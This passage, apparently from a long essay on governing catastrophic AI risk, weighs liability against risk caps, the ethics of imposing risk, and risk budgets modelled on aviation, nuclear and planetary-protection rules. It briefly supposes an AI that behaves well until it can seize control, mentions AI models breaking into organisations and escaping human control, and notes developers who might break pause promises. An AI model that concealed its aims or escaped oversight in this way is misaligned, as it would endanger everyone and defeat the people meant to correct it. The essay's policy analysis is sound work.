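Economists have come closer to the question by asking people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) reviewed this research in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*. They define catastrophe aversion as preferring, for the same expected number of deaths, that the deaths be less bunched together. Suppose one hazard will certainly kill 200 people and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Both have an expected toll of 200, but a catastrophe-averse person would rather face the first.

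Most of the evidence suggests that people are not catastrophe-averse. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 suggest that people prefer the more catastrophic option, 3 suggest that they avoid it, and 3 are mixed. In one set of experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, at least 70% of participants chose to gamble with more lives rather than accept a smaller number of certain deaths. Part of the gamble's appeal is presumably the chance that nobody will die.

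The wording of a survey question can reverse the result. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants chose between saving exactly 200 of 600 people threatened by a disease and taking a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, but when the same outcomes were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Wording would probably also affect answers to a survey that asked directly for an acceptable probability of human extinction, so a figure from a single poll would deserve little weight.

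These results weaken one argument from the collider dispute. Kent's comparison with 120 certain deaths depends on society being averse to risk, and many people apparently aren't, in this sense. Kent could reply that they ought to be, and that surveys of people's preferences can't settle what a government should do.

But these studies offer little support for the risks AI developers take. In most of them, fewer than a thousand people were at risk, and Rheinberger and Treich warn that the choices were hypothetical and that few people are used to thinking like a government planner. Participants also chose between two responses to an existing threat, whereas an AI developer creates a new threat and expects to profit from it. People might accept a gamble in the first case but refuse it in the second.

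Even a strong preference for gambling would not make a large risk of extinction acceptable. Someone with this preference might measure how bad a disaster is by the square root of the number of deaths, so that four times as many deaths is only twice as bad. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, and not future generations, this person would still consider a 1% chance that everyone dies as bad as 800,000 certain deaths. Someone who counted expected deaths would put the figure at 80 million.

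A more useful survey would state the probability of catastrophe, the benefits, who receives them and what would happen if the developer held back. Researchers could then vary each of these to find where people stop accepting the risk. Respondents might still behave differently outside the survey. Someone who says that no risk of extinction is acceptable may keep paying for a product from a company that takes such a risk. Developers may also act differently from what they say, for example by promising to pause and then finding a reason to continue.

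## Whether limits on harm are enough

The organisations that AI models broke into in 2026 could at least ask the developers to pay for any damage. Many rules about dangerous conduct are harm limits like this, which forbid or penalise damage to others. For example, a law might make a factory pay for poisoning a river. A risk limit caps the probability of damage that an actor may create, even if no damage follows. Speed limits are a rough example, since a driver can break one without hitting anybody.

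An order that preserves shares might seem to need only harm limits, because its purpose is to stop principals from taking what others hold. The argument that it also needs risk limits has four steps:

1. Share preservation promises each principal something to keep.
2. A principal that gambles with everyone's survival and wins has damaged nobody, so it has broken no harm limit.
3. If it loses, there is nobody to compensate and nobody to punish.
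4. Protection against such gambles therefore has to come beforehand and act on the probability.

People want a share for what they can do with it, so a catastrophe that takes everything from everybody does not preserve their shares. A critic of step 1 might object that a share is only a fraction, and that no principal gains relative to another in such a catastrophe. But by that definition, human extinction would preserve everyone's share, which is absurd. The other steps depend on how well penalties work when the harm is enormous, and on whether a gamble that succeeds leaves everyone else unharmed.

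### Injurers who cannot pay

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, surveys a standard economic model in which making injurers pay controls risk very well. A firm spends *x* on precautions, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that would cost its victims *h*. The best level of precaution for society is the one that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

A firm that has to pay for all the harm it causes bears the cost of both its precautions and the harm, so it has a reason to choose the level of precaution that minimizes the total. A court only needs to measure the damage afterwards, while a regulator setting that level would have to know what each precaution costs and how well it works.

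This no longer holds when the firm's assets, *y*, are smaller than *h*. The firm can't lose more than it has, so it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 liability as though it were $30,000.

Suppose a firm worth $50 million could spend $1 million to lower the chance of a billion-dollar accident from 2% to 1%. That would prevent $10 million of expected harm but save the firm only $500,000, so the firm doesn't spend the money. Firms like this also take on too many dangerous projects. In another of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

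Liability that bankrupts a careless firm leaves its owners worse off than they would have been without the law. In an extinction, the owners would lose everything whether or not they were liable, so liability gives them no reason to be more careful than they already are for their own sake. In the hundred-principal example, a risk-neutral owner who was only that careful still accepted a risk of up to 50%. People might survive a permanent loss of control over AI, but probably no court would have the power to make anyone pay.

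Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether they would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. Liability also costs less to run, since courts act only after harm has occurred. But these advantages matter little in a catastrophe, when nobody can pay for the harm or sue over it. Shavell concludes that society should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment.

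A firm that only has to follow safety rules doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it has no reason to run fewer projects, and many small risks can add up to a large one. Regulators also make mistakes because they lack information. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) finds that using liability and regulation together is generally best.

A government can also act beforehand without a cap, by charging for expected harm. In one of Shavell's examples, a firm with $100,000 releases pollution that has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage. The firm could not pay for the damage, but it can pay a tax equal to the expected harm, $10,000.

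A tax like this on extinction risk would be so large that it would work as a cap. If each of eight billion lives counts as $10 million, a 1% chance of extinction has an expected cost of $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Even a one-in-a-million chance would cost $80 billion. A few companies could pay that, but none could pay the tax on a risk anywhere near 1%.

### The best case for liability

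Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks liability can do much more than this suggests. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. He is responding to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who see tort law (the law on when victims can recover their losses) mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives.

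In his forum post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two shortcomings in current US law. Victims have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages (damages beyond the harm done) only in narrow circumstances. Weil would make developers strictly liable, so they would pay even if they were careful. In Noema, he compares advanced AI to dynamite and wild animals.

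In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter the worst outcomes. If an AI system killed a million people, the award would bankrupt the company, so it would have no further financial reason to prevent an even higher toll. Weil therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages to awards for smaller accidents that a company can survive, so that it pays for the expected liability from catastrophes before one happens.

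If a way of training models carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, the expected harm is $100 million. If it also carries a 1-in-100 chance of a minor accident, a court could make the company bear the expected harm of the disaster by charging it $10 billion for each minor accident.

The company could then cut its expected bill from $100 million to $10 million by making minor accidents ten times rarer, without reducing the risk of the disaster. Weil acknowledges this problem in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants damages to depend heavily on how closely the minor harm is linked to the catastrophic risk, so that a company pays most for the accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. A court would need to know a great deal about AI to judge how close that link is.

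Companies would also have a stronger reason to hide near misses. The break-ins of 2026 came to light because OpenAI disclosed its own failure, and it might have hesitated if disclosure had made it liable for billions in damages. Shavell's standard remedy for injurers who often escape liability is to raise damages to *h*/*q*, where *h* is the harm and *q* is the fraction of injurers that courts catch. That works for a firm that secretly dumps waste, but not for a catastrophe that destroys the courts, because *q* would be zero.

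Some catastrophes may come without any warning. Weil concedes that liability can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. The clearest case where this condition fails would be an AI that behaved well until it could seize control.

Weil has also proposed making developers buy insurance, with the required cover rising as their models become more dangerous (Harvard College, 2026). Insurers will charge careless developers more if they can see how careful each one is, but Shavell's analysis suggests that compulsory insurance can backfire if they can't. For example, a utility with $200 million would pay for inspections if its own money were at stake, but may neglect them if it has to buy a billion-dollar policy from an insurer that never sees them. Insurers can't pay for the end of the world either, so they have no financial reason to include that risk in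 the premium.

These proposals could still do a lot of good, especially for disasters that kill thousands of people but leave society working. But a $10 billion charge for an accident that did little damage is a charge for risk. The best version of liability therefore supports step 4, although it has courts price the risk instead of capping it. Tan's deposit for states racing to build AGI is similar, since it takes the money before the danger arrives.

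### Whether a lucky gamble wrongs anyone

Step 2 assumes that a successful gamble does no damage. One reason to doubt this is that a gamble with everyone's survival can cause fear even if it succeeds. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why people shouldn't be free to do anything to others as long as they pay full compensation. If anyone were free to break your arm as long as they paid for it, you might feel the same kind of fear every day, and if nobody ever did it, nobody would owe you anything for that fear.

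Fear can't be the whole objection, though. A laboratory that kept its gamble secret would frighten nobody, but secrecy would hardly make the gamble better. Nozick also saw that probability is a problem for theories of rights. If killing people violates their rights, it is hard to say how likely an action must be to kill them before it violates their rights too.

A right not to be exposed to any risk, however small, would rule out nearly everything people do, including driving to work and lighting a stove in a block of flats. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, avoids this result by treating risks as something people exchange. Drivers endanger one another, but they are all better off than they would be without roads. In a passage quoted in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), Hansson holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only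 if the exposure is part of a fair social arrangement for risk-taking from which that person benefits.

A principal that endangers everyone for its own gain fails this test. The hundred principals who each ran a 1% risk to double their wealth also fail it, because although they exposed one another equally, each one's expected wealth fell from 1 unit to 0.73. A project that might cure most diseases could pass, if everyone got the cures and the risk was low enough. People with different attitudes to risk will disagree about how low that is.

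Legal philosophers still dispute whether a risk that never materialises wrongs anyone. Claire Finkelstein has argued that exposure to risk is itself a harm, while Stephen Perry has argued that it isn't. John Oberdiek has suggested that imposing a risk takes away safe options, much as a hidden trap makes part of a path unsafe even for a walker who misses it. This account seems to fit catastrophic risk well, because the people exposed to it have nowhere safe to go.

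Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a cautious investor whose adviser secretly stakes her retirement savings on a wild bet and wins. If she cares about risk only because it affects how much money she ends up with, she has lost nothing. If she also values not having her savings gambled, she has lost something even though the bet paid off.

The case for risk limits doesn't depend on whether a gamble that harms nobody still wrongs the people exposed to it. Governments can justify speed limits by the accidents they prevent, without deciding whether a speeding driver who hit nobody wronged the pedestrians. But the question matters for what should happen after a gamble succeeds. If the people exposed to it have no complaint, it is harder to explain why they should be able to punish the gambler or claim part of the winnings.

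### Whose attitude to risk should count

Suppose a doctor has to choose between two treatments for an unconscious patient. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise does no harm, so its expected loss is slightly lower, at 1.8 years. The philosopher Johanna Thoma uses this example in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) to argue that sensible people can value every year of life equally and still choose differently. If so, the doctor needs to know whose attitude to risk to apply.

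Thoma describes three answers: the doctor may use any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own; the doctor must use one particular attitude, whatever the patient thinks; or the doctor should defer to the patient. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks the doctor should defer to the patient's attitude if it is known, and otherwise use the most cautious reasonable attitude.

Buchak's example is a driver who finds that the back seat belts in a shared car are broken. The driver would need everyone's permission to set off with broken belts, but could fix them and arrive late without permission, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk.

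Clatterbuck and colleagues object that limits on harm account only for what people might lose. A client whose financial adviser is too cautious misses a chance to get richer, and also has grounds for complaint. Hecht, another philosopher, argues that a gamble on someone's behalf can be right if it might lift them to a minimally decent life. A very poor person might say the same about risky AI that could end poverty.

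When one decision sets the risk for everybody, the decision-maker cannot defer to each person's preference, because people want different levels of risk. Buchak concludes that a decision for a group should follow the group's most cautious reasonable members. Scharding, whose view Thoma also reports, would use the population's average attitude to risk.

These rules can give very different results. Suppose that, for some project, 10 of 100 principals would accept a risk of up to 0.1%, 50 would accept 1%, 30 would accept 3%, and 10 would accept 20%. Buchak's rule would allow 0.1%, if that much caution is reasonable. Averaging the limits would allow 3.4%, more than half of which comes from the ten most risk-tolerant principals. With no common rule, any one of those ten could impose a 20% risk on the rest.

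Thoma finds none of the existing arguments conclusive. Experiments don't help much either, since a review she cites found that people are sometimes more cautious and sometimes bolder when choosing for others than for themselves. But catastrophic risk differs from the medical case in a way that favours caution, because a cautious principal can't opt out of a risk that someone else takes with the whole world, while a bold principal can still take risks with its own share, such as by investing it or trying a dangerous sport.

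That doesn't mean the most timid person should have a veto. Buchak's rule depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable", and somebody has to decide that. If refusing all risk counted as reasonable, Hansson's objection would apply to the rule.

### Whether an AI agent should copy its user

In the laboratory race, a short description of a bold executive made AI agents gamble much more. Whether agents should follow their users like this depends partly on what an agent is. Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, contrast two models. A proxy agent represents its user, as a personal assistant or an estate's executor does, and should handle risk as the user would. An off-the-shelf tool comes with an attitude to risk that its developer has set or limited, much as a pension company offers a few portfolios and leaves out the riskiest.

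The case for proxies is that people's attitudes to risk are their own business. An assistant that booked only safe restaurants for an adventurous diner would represent her badly. But Clatterbuck and colleagues also think that a self-driving car shouldn't copy a user who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, and that developers should restrict agents that could expose other people to reckless risks.

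Copying can also go wrong with cautious users. A car might speed for a person who hates being late, because speeding gives the best chance of arriving on time. An agent that learns its user is cautious about one thing may therefore endanger strangers to protect that thing.

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) argues that the right attitude to risk depends on whom an agent acts for. She imagines an automated rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. A human coordinator facing this choice once might reasonably save the one. But the company that designs the system is in effect making the choice many times. In a hundred independent cases, the safe option saves 100 people, while the gamble saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. An agent acting for its user may therefore be risk-averse,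 while one acting for its designer or a regulator should be risk-neutral.

This argument for making AI agents bolder depends on the cases being independent and on one failure not preventing later successes. If a shared flaw made all hundred rescues succeed or fail together, the gamble would have a 50% chance of saving nobody, and the designer would have the same reason for caution as the coordinator, on a much larger scale. Copies of one AI model may well share such a flaw.

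Catastrophic gambles are worse still, because the first failure ends the series. Repeating them leads almost certainly to disaster, rather than to an average result as in Thoma's example.

Even a risk-neutral designer would restrain these agents if it counted everyone's losses. In the hundred-principal example, counting them lowered the acceptable risk from 50% to about 1%. For catastrophes, it can matter more whose losses the agent counts than whose attitude to risk it copies.

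Thoma adds that overriding someone's choice is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make. An investor can decide how much risk to take with her own money, so her agent has good reason to follow her, but she has no such authority over her neighbours' survival. An agent could therefore copy its user's attitude to risk when the user's own share is at stake, and follow a common limit when the danger falls on everyone. Most decisions affect other people a little, so developers would still have to judge when a risk to others is serious enough for the common limit to apply.

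### What a limit takes from bold principals

A risk limit denies a bold principal its best chance of getting ahead, but forbids a cautious one only what that principal would never have done. Someone who cares about preserving shares could therefore object that the limit itself shifts shares.

This complaint is strongest when the bold principal is also small. An established developer may be able to afford the precautions that bring a project under the limit, while a newcomer with the same idea can't, which widens the established developer's lead. Shavell makes a similar point about rules that require firms to have a minimum level of assets. A chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of damage, but its expected damage might be only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who could easily pay for the risk they create.

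Having no limit also shifts shares, because principals that refuse to gamble fall behind those that gamble and win. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to Chicago traffic that moves at 20 miles an hour over the speed limit, so that cautious drivers have to speed to keep up. No rule fully satisfies both bold and cautious principals. A limit denies the bold a gain, but without one the cautious must either lose part of their share or endanger all of it. Since share preservation is a promise that principals will keep what they have, the cautious seem to have the better claim under it.

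Risk-tolerant actors might still deserve compensation for being restrained. Nozick thought that people who forbid someone an ordinary activity because it is unusually dangerous when she does it should compensate her for the disadvantage. His example was a driver with epilepsy. Others may forbid her to drive, but since nearly everyone else can, they owe her something such as the cost of taxis. He didn't extend this to people who want to play Russian roulette with unwilling victims.

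His distinction helps with a problem in the hundred-principal example, where everybody could demand payment for not starting a dangerous project. If a limit kept small firms or poor countries from using AI in ways that had become a normal part of earning a living, the others would owe them access to safer systems or a share of the proceeds, but the others would owe nothing to a principal merely for giving up a gamble with everyone's lives. Building the most advanced AI currently looks more like such a gamble, since very few people do it, but this could change as the technology spreads.

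### Delay and inaction

A limit that delays advanced AI can also cause deaths, because people may die during the delay from diseases the AI would have cured. About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over eight billion. On the extremely generous assumption that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to as many deaths, in expectation, as a 0.7% chance of killing everyone alive.

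Even if AI would prevent every death, a one-year delay would save lives in expectation if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. If AI would prevent one death in ten, a cut of 0.07 points would be enough. A ten-year delay that lowered the risk by only one point would lose more lives than it saved under the first assumption, and save slightly more than it lost under the second. Limits that slow development without making it much safer are hard to justify, because people whom AI might have saved would die during the delay.

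Counting future generations greatly changes the answer. Nick Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point could be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because the future might contain so many people. Those who care mainly about people alive today will not accept that figure. Jones's model shows how much risk they might accept. In it, a society offered both faster growth and a halved death rate accepted a 29% chance of extinction.

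People also differ in how much a delay would harm them. A patient with a year to live has much more to gain from haste than a healthy child has. Doctors can often let the patient try an experimental drug without endangering anyone else. But rushing a technology that might kill everyone also puts the child at risk, and it doesn't follow from the patient's need that the child should bear that risk.

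A limit won't always slow activity down, either. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that courts' mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages firms from useful activity. Safety standards set in advance can reduce this uncertainty, particularly if a firm that meets them faces smaller penalties or none. Their argument concerns ordinary accidents and would be of little use for a project that no standard could make safe.

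Finally, doing nothing can also be risky. Suppose humanity faces a 0.2% chance of extinction each year from pandemics and other dangers, and an AI project would halve this but has a 1% chance of causing extinction itself. After about ten years, the total risk would be lower with the project than without it. A limit on only the added 1% would forbid the project even though it would make everyone safer in the long run. Kent's objection to the asteroid test doesn't apply here, because this project would reduce the existing danger, not just be compared with it.

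A sensible limit would therefore apply to a project's effect on the total risk. Any developer could abuse this limit by claiming that its AI will protect the world, and developers who believe they are safer than their rivals may make that claim sincerely. Someone other than the developer would have to estimate the project's effect on the risk.

People can also usually reverse a decision to wait, unlike a decision to go ahead. If two more years of research would halve the project's risk, the delay would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk from the project while exposing everyone to about 0.2 points of extra risk from pandemics and other dangers. Going ahead now would be safer if the research reduced the project's risk by less than 0.2 points.

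## Setting and enforcing a shared limit on risk

Regulators already cap the probability of some disasters. The best-known cap is aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, applies this limit separately to each "catastrophic failure condition", meaning a fault in an aircraft's systems that would kill at least two people and usually destroy the plane. The limit is therefore much narrower than a cap on how often airliners may crash, though people often quote it as one.

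British regulators worked out the number for Concorde. They estimated that a severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft system failures caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all such failures together to cause less than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each one a hundredth of that limit.

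This limits the risk per hour of flight but not the number of hours flown. If a type of aircraft had a hundred such faults, each exactly at the limit, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would have about one catastrophic failure a year, and a fleet that flew twice as much would have about two.

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Manufacturers instead calculate how combinations of smaller failures could bring a plane down. Two systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, if the failures are independent. The manufacturer has to check separately for anything that could disable both, such as a fire or a shared design error. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it won't accept a low calculated probability as an exception if experience suggests that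 the failure can happen.

### Reactors and spacecraft

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set goals for how much risk a reactor should add for people living nearby. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people within a mile, or to the risk of death from cancer for people within ten miles. At the US death rates listed in What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, these limits come to roughly one in 2 million and one in 500,000 per person per year. Analysts model how accidents might unfold and compare the results with these limits. But the goals aren't regulations, and the NRC doesn't treat them as a sufficient basis for licensing a plant.

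In 1983 the NRC had also adopted a target for the reactor itself, that the chance of a large-scale core melt should be less than 1 in 10,000 per year, but it left this target out of the 1986 policy. NRC advisers later asked the Commission to make a similar figure a fundamental goal. The Commission refused, although the figure is still used as a benchmark. A hundred reactors that each exactly met it would together have about a 1% chance of at least one core melt each year, and a 63% chance over a century. Society might tolerate that, because a containment building can stop a core melt from killing anyone.

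Space scientists have come closest to capping total risk. They want to stop spacecraft from carrying Earth's microbes to places that might have their own life, because contamination could ruin the search for it. The current policy of the international Committee on Space Research (COSPAR, 2026) includes a general limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance that a planetary body becomes contaminated while scientists are still exploring it for life. For Mars this period lasts 50 years from each launch, and for icy worlds such as Jupiter's moon Europa it lasts a thousand years.

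In 1969, COSPAR limited this risk to 1 in 1,000 for all spacefaring nations together and allotted each a fraction, according to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006). Today COSPAR mostly limits the risk from individual missions. A mission to an icy world must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing a living microbe into any region warm enough for it to multiply. Ten missions to the same moon, each at that limit, would use up the general limit of 1 in 1,000.

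### Dividing a risk budget

Suppose governments agreed to cap the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and divided this equally among a hundred actors, allowing each a risk of about 0.01% a year. If all of them used their full allowance and none exceeded it, the chance of catastrophe over a century would still be 63%, as with the reactors. To keep the century's total at 1%, their combined risk would have to be about 0.01% a year, or roughly one in a million for each actor.

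An annual cap therefore protects only weakly against an irreversible loss. COSPAR's general limit is better designed because it covers a whole period of exploration. The dangerous period for AI has no obvious end, but a risk budget could still cover several decades, with less left for later years if actors used more of it early.

The authority can set an upper limit on the total risk by adding up the projects' allowances, because the chance that at least one project causes a catastrophe is never more than the sum of their individual chances. This holds whether or not the risks are independent, as long as each project's estimate includes any danger the project creates by provoking others.

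Dividing the budget is more contentious. The table shows what would happen to a principal that wants to run a risk of 0.5% a year, fifty times the allowance it would get under an equal split.

| Division of the 1% | What the principal would need | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among the hundred principals | It could not go ahead | A principal could split itself into fifty companies |
| In proportion to each principal's share | Half the world's resources | The richest could endanger everyone most |
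| Equally, with tradable permits | 49 permits from other principals | Unused permits would find buyers |

Dividing the budget equally among people would avoid the problem of companies splitting themselves up. Each of eight billion people would have an allowance of about one in 800 billion. The principal would need to obtain the allowances of four billion people, which would be close to asking humanity for permission.

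Division by share is easier to justify than it first appears, because a large owner has more to lose than a small one. But people don't care about survival in proportion to their wealth, so it is hard to see why wealth should determine how much risk somebody may impose on others.

Permits would direct the risk budget to where it produces the largest gains. In the earlier example of a hundred principals with one unit of wealth each, one might have a project that would double its unit at a 0.5% risk of destroying everything. The other 99 would together lose about half a unit in expectation, while the owner would gain nearly a whole unit. The owner could pay each of them slightly more than 0.005 units in advance and still expect to come out about half a unit ahead. Dividing the budget equally without allowing trade would forbid this project, even though it could leave everybody richer in expectation.

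Trading could also increase the danger. If only ten of the hundred principals had a use for their allowances, the risk without trading would be about 0.1% a year. If the other ninety could sell theirs, the risk might rise to the full 1%. Cautious principals could buy permits and leave them unused, but each would pay the whole cost of making everyone safer, so most would wait for somebody else to do it. An authority that allows trading should therefore set a lower cap than one that doesn't. It would also have to decide whether people who sell nothing deserve part of the money, since they bear the same risk as the sellers.

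### Voting on the limit

Somebody also has to choose the 1% limit. The decision rule affects both how well the group avoids mistakes and whose preferences prevail. The next table combines two examples from earlier sections. In one, five actors judge whether an act is harmful (*V* = −1) or beneficial (*V* = +1), and their errors are independent. In the other, five countries want the planet cooled by 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2 degrees.

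| Votes needed out of five | Harmful act goes ahead | Beneficial act goes ahead | Cooling chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 58% | over 99% | 2 degrees |
| Three (majority) | 3% | 97% | 0.4 degrees |
| Four | 0.3% | 82% | 0.2 degrees |
| Five (any country can veto) | 0.01% | 42% | 0 degrees |

Giving every country a veto stops almost all harmful acts, but it also blocks more than half of the beneficial ones and lets any country demand payment for its consent. Majority rule leads to the fewest mistakes overall when harmful and beneficial acts are equally common and equally important, but it allows three countries to impose a danger on two that would suffer far more from it.

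Weitzman derived a voting rule for free-driver problems from the relative cost of these two errors. If each unit of cooling above a country's ideal hurts it *k* times as much as each unit below, the vote needed to raise the level is

*k*/(*k* + 1).

A smaller share of the votes, 1/(*k* + 1), is enough to lower the level. Weitzman proves that this rule selects the level with the smallest combined loss. He sets *k* at 3, "somewhat arbitrarily", so an increase needs three-quarters of the votes and a reduction needs one quarter. In the example with five countries, four support going from 0 to 0.2 degrees, which is enough, but only three support going to 0.4. One country would like to return to 0, but one vote in five is less than a quarter. The level therefore stays at 0.2, which is also the best common choice.

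With a catastrophe, *k* could be very large. If too much risk were 99 times as bad as too little, an increase would need 99% of the votes, which would almost give each principal a veto. The choice of threshold matters less when *k* is moderate. Of the hundred principals in the previous section, 10 would accept a risk of 0.1%, 50 would accept 1%, 30 would accept 3% and 10 would accept 20%. A simple majority and a three-quarters vote would both set the limit at 1%, and only a requirement above 90% would lower it to 0.1%.

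Weitzman admits that the proof needs strong assumptions. Every country must have the same *k*, and its loss must grow steadily with distance from its ideal. He also thinks free-driver problems may be easier to settle than cuts in emissions, because countries don't have to divide up the cost of complying. Restraint over cooling costs almost nothing, but restraint over AI could mean that a developer loses its market or a state loses its military lead, so those who are outvoted would have a strong reason to ignore the result. Weitzman would give an international assembly the power to penalise those who do, but he calls the proposal almost surely naive, since very few international votes have ever been binding.

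Allowing a quarter of the votes to lower the level seems especially useful for AI, because a worried minority could then stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. This would cause some needless interruptions, and it wouldn't help once a catastrophe had begun or once people had copied an openly released model.

### Estimating a risk that has never happened

All of these schemes require someone to measure a project's risk. Aviation regulators had records of accidents and failed parts, but the early space scientists had no records of contaminated planets, which makes the space scientists' experience more relevant to AI.

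They wrote the probability of contaminating Mars as a product,

*P* = *N* × *R* × *P*(survival) × *P*(impact) × *P*(release) × *P*(growth),

where *N* is the number of microbes on the spacecraft before sterilisation and *R* is the fraction that sterilisation leaves alive. Engineers could measure or model most of these terms. The exception was the chance that a microbe from Earth would grow on Mars. The National Research Council reports that estimates of this one number varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. An agency that believed the lowest estimate could have sent ten billion times as many living microbes as one that believed the highest, and both would have met the same limit.

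A 1978 committee "reluctantly" recommended a figure below 1 in 10 billion for most of Mars. In 1984, COSPAR stopped basing its policy mainly on probability and instead set precautions for each category of mission. A typical Mars lander may now carry no more than 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, a limit technicians can check by counting. But the National Research Council notes that growing microbes in a laboratory can miss up to 99% of those present. A spore limit also still depends on an assumption about how likely the spores are to grow, even if nobody states the probability.

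The capability thresholds in AI developers' policies rest on a similar unstated assumption about how likely a model just below the threshold is to cause a disaster. The higher that probability is, the less safe the threshold is.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that advanced AI poses a more basic problem than missing data, which is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Doctors who test a new drug, by contrast, know what liver damage looks like and need only find out how often the drug causes it. Analysts also tend to assume that future AI disasters will resemble past ones.

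One proposed remedy is to have two separate groups work in turn. The first writes detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes. The second, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then combine the results. The method is modelled on an exercise in which the US government requires insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined terrorist attack. In the 2024 version, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind speed and the amount of explosive specified. The underwriters would only estimate risk, so the method doesn't require insurers to be able to cover the losses from a global catastrophe.

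A developer's risk estimate depends on how many scenarios it has considered. Suppose there are twenty ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 0.1% chance per year, for a true total of about 2%. None has happened yet, so someone who relied only on past events would estimate zero. A team that had thought of five of them would estimate 0.5%, and one that had thought of fifteen would estimate 1.5%. Under a risk budget, the developer that had thought of the fewest scenarios would look the safest. This is a good reason to have someone other than developers write the scenarios, and Carpenter and colleagues recommend that the writers and the underwriters stay independent of each other.

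*Dark Speculation* offers a procedure and a mathematical model of it, but doesn't estimate AI risk. The Atlanta exercise also covers only the easier part, estimating the damage if the bomb goes off. Insurers can do that because they know what buildings in Atlanta are worth, but they have nothing comparable for estimating the chance that an AI system escapes human control. Carpenter and colleagues expect detailed scenarios to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency. But a vivid story can also make an unlikely event feel more probable, and the underwriters would have to resist that effect.

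Even careful experts would probably still disagree about a project's risk, and the outcome could then depend on how an authority combined their estimates. If four experts put the risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 2.8%, which would break a 1% limit. The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same in either direction, is 0.3%, which would satisfy it. The NRC chose ordinary averages for its reactor goals so that a small chance of a very high risk would count heavily. The same choice makes sense for catastrophes, although it gives a single alarmist a lot of influence.

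COSPAR handles uncertainty by placing the burden of proof on the mission's team. Since 2026 it has put every mission to an icy world under the stricter rules unless the team can show that the chance of reaching a warm region is below 1 in 10,000. Scientists planning a mission to Jupiter's moon Ganymede met this standard by calculating that material from a crash would take at least 7,000 years to sink that far. An equivalent rule for AI would treat each new leading model as dangerous until its developer showed otherwise. This would delay some harmless models but also give developers a reason to pay for better methods of estimating risk.

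The actor who wants to go ahead should not be the one who estimates the risk. Space agencies are a poor model for this separation. *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (Cowing, 2024) reports that NASA's Europa Clipper mission has to keep its chance of contaminating an ocean below 1 in 10,000, but NASA wrote that requirement for its own spacecraft. Aircraft makers also do their own calculations, but the FAA can refuse to certify the plane. Leading AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether their evidence is good enough.

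### What current AI rules limit

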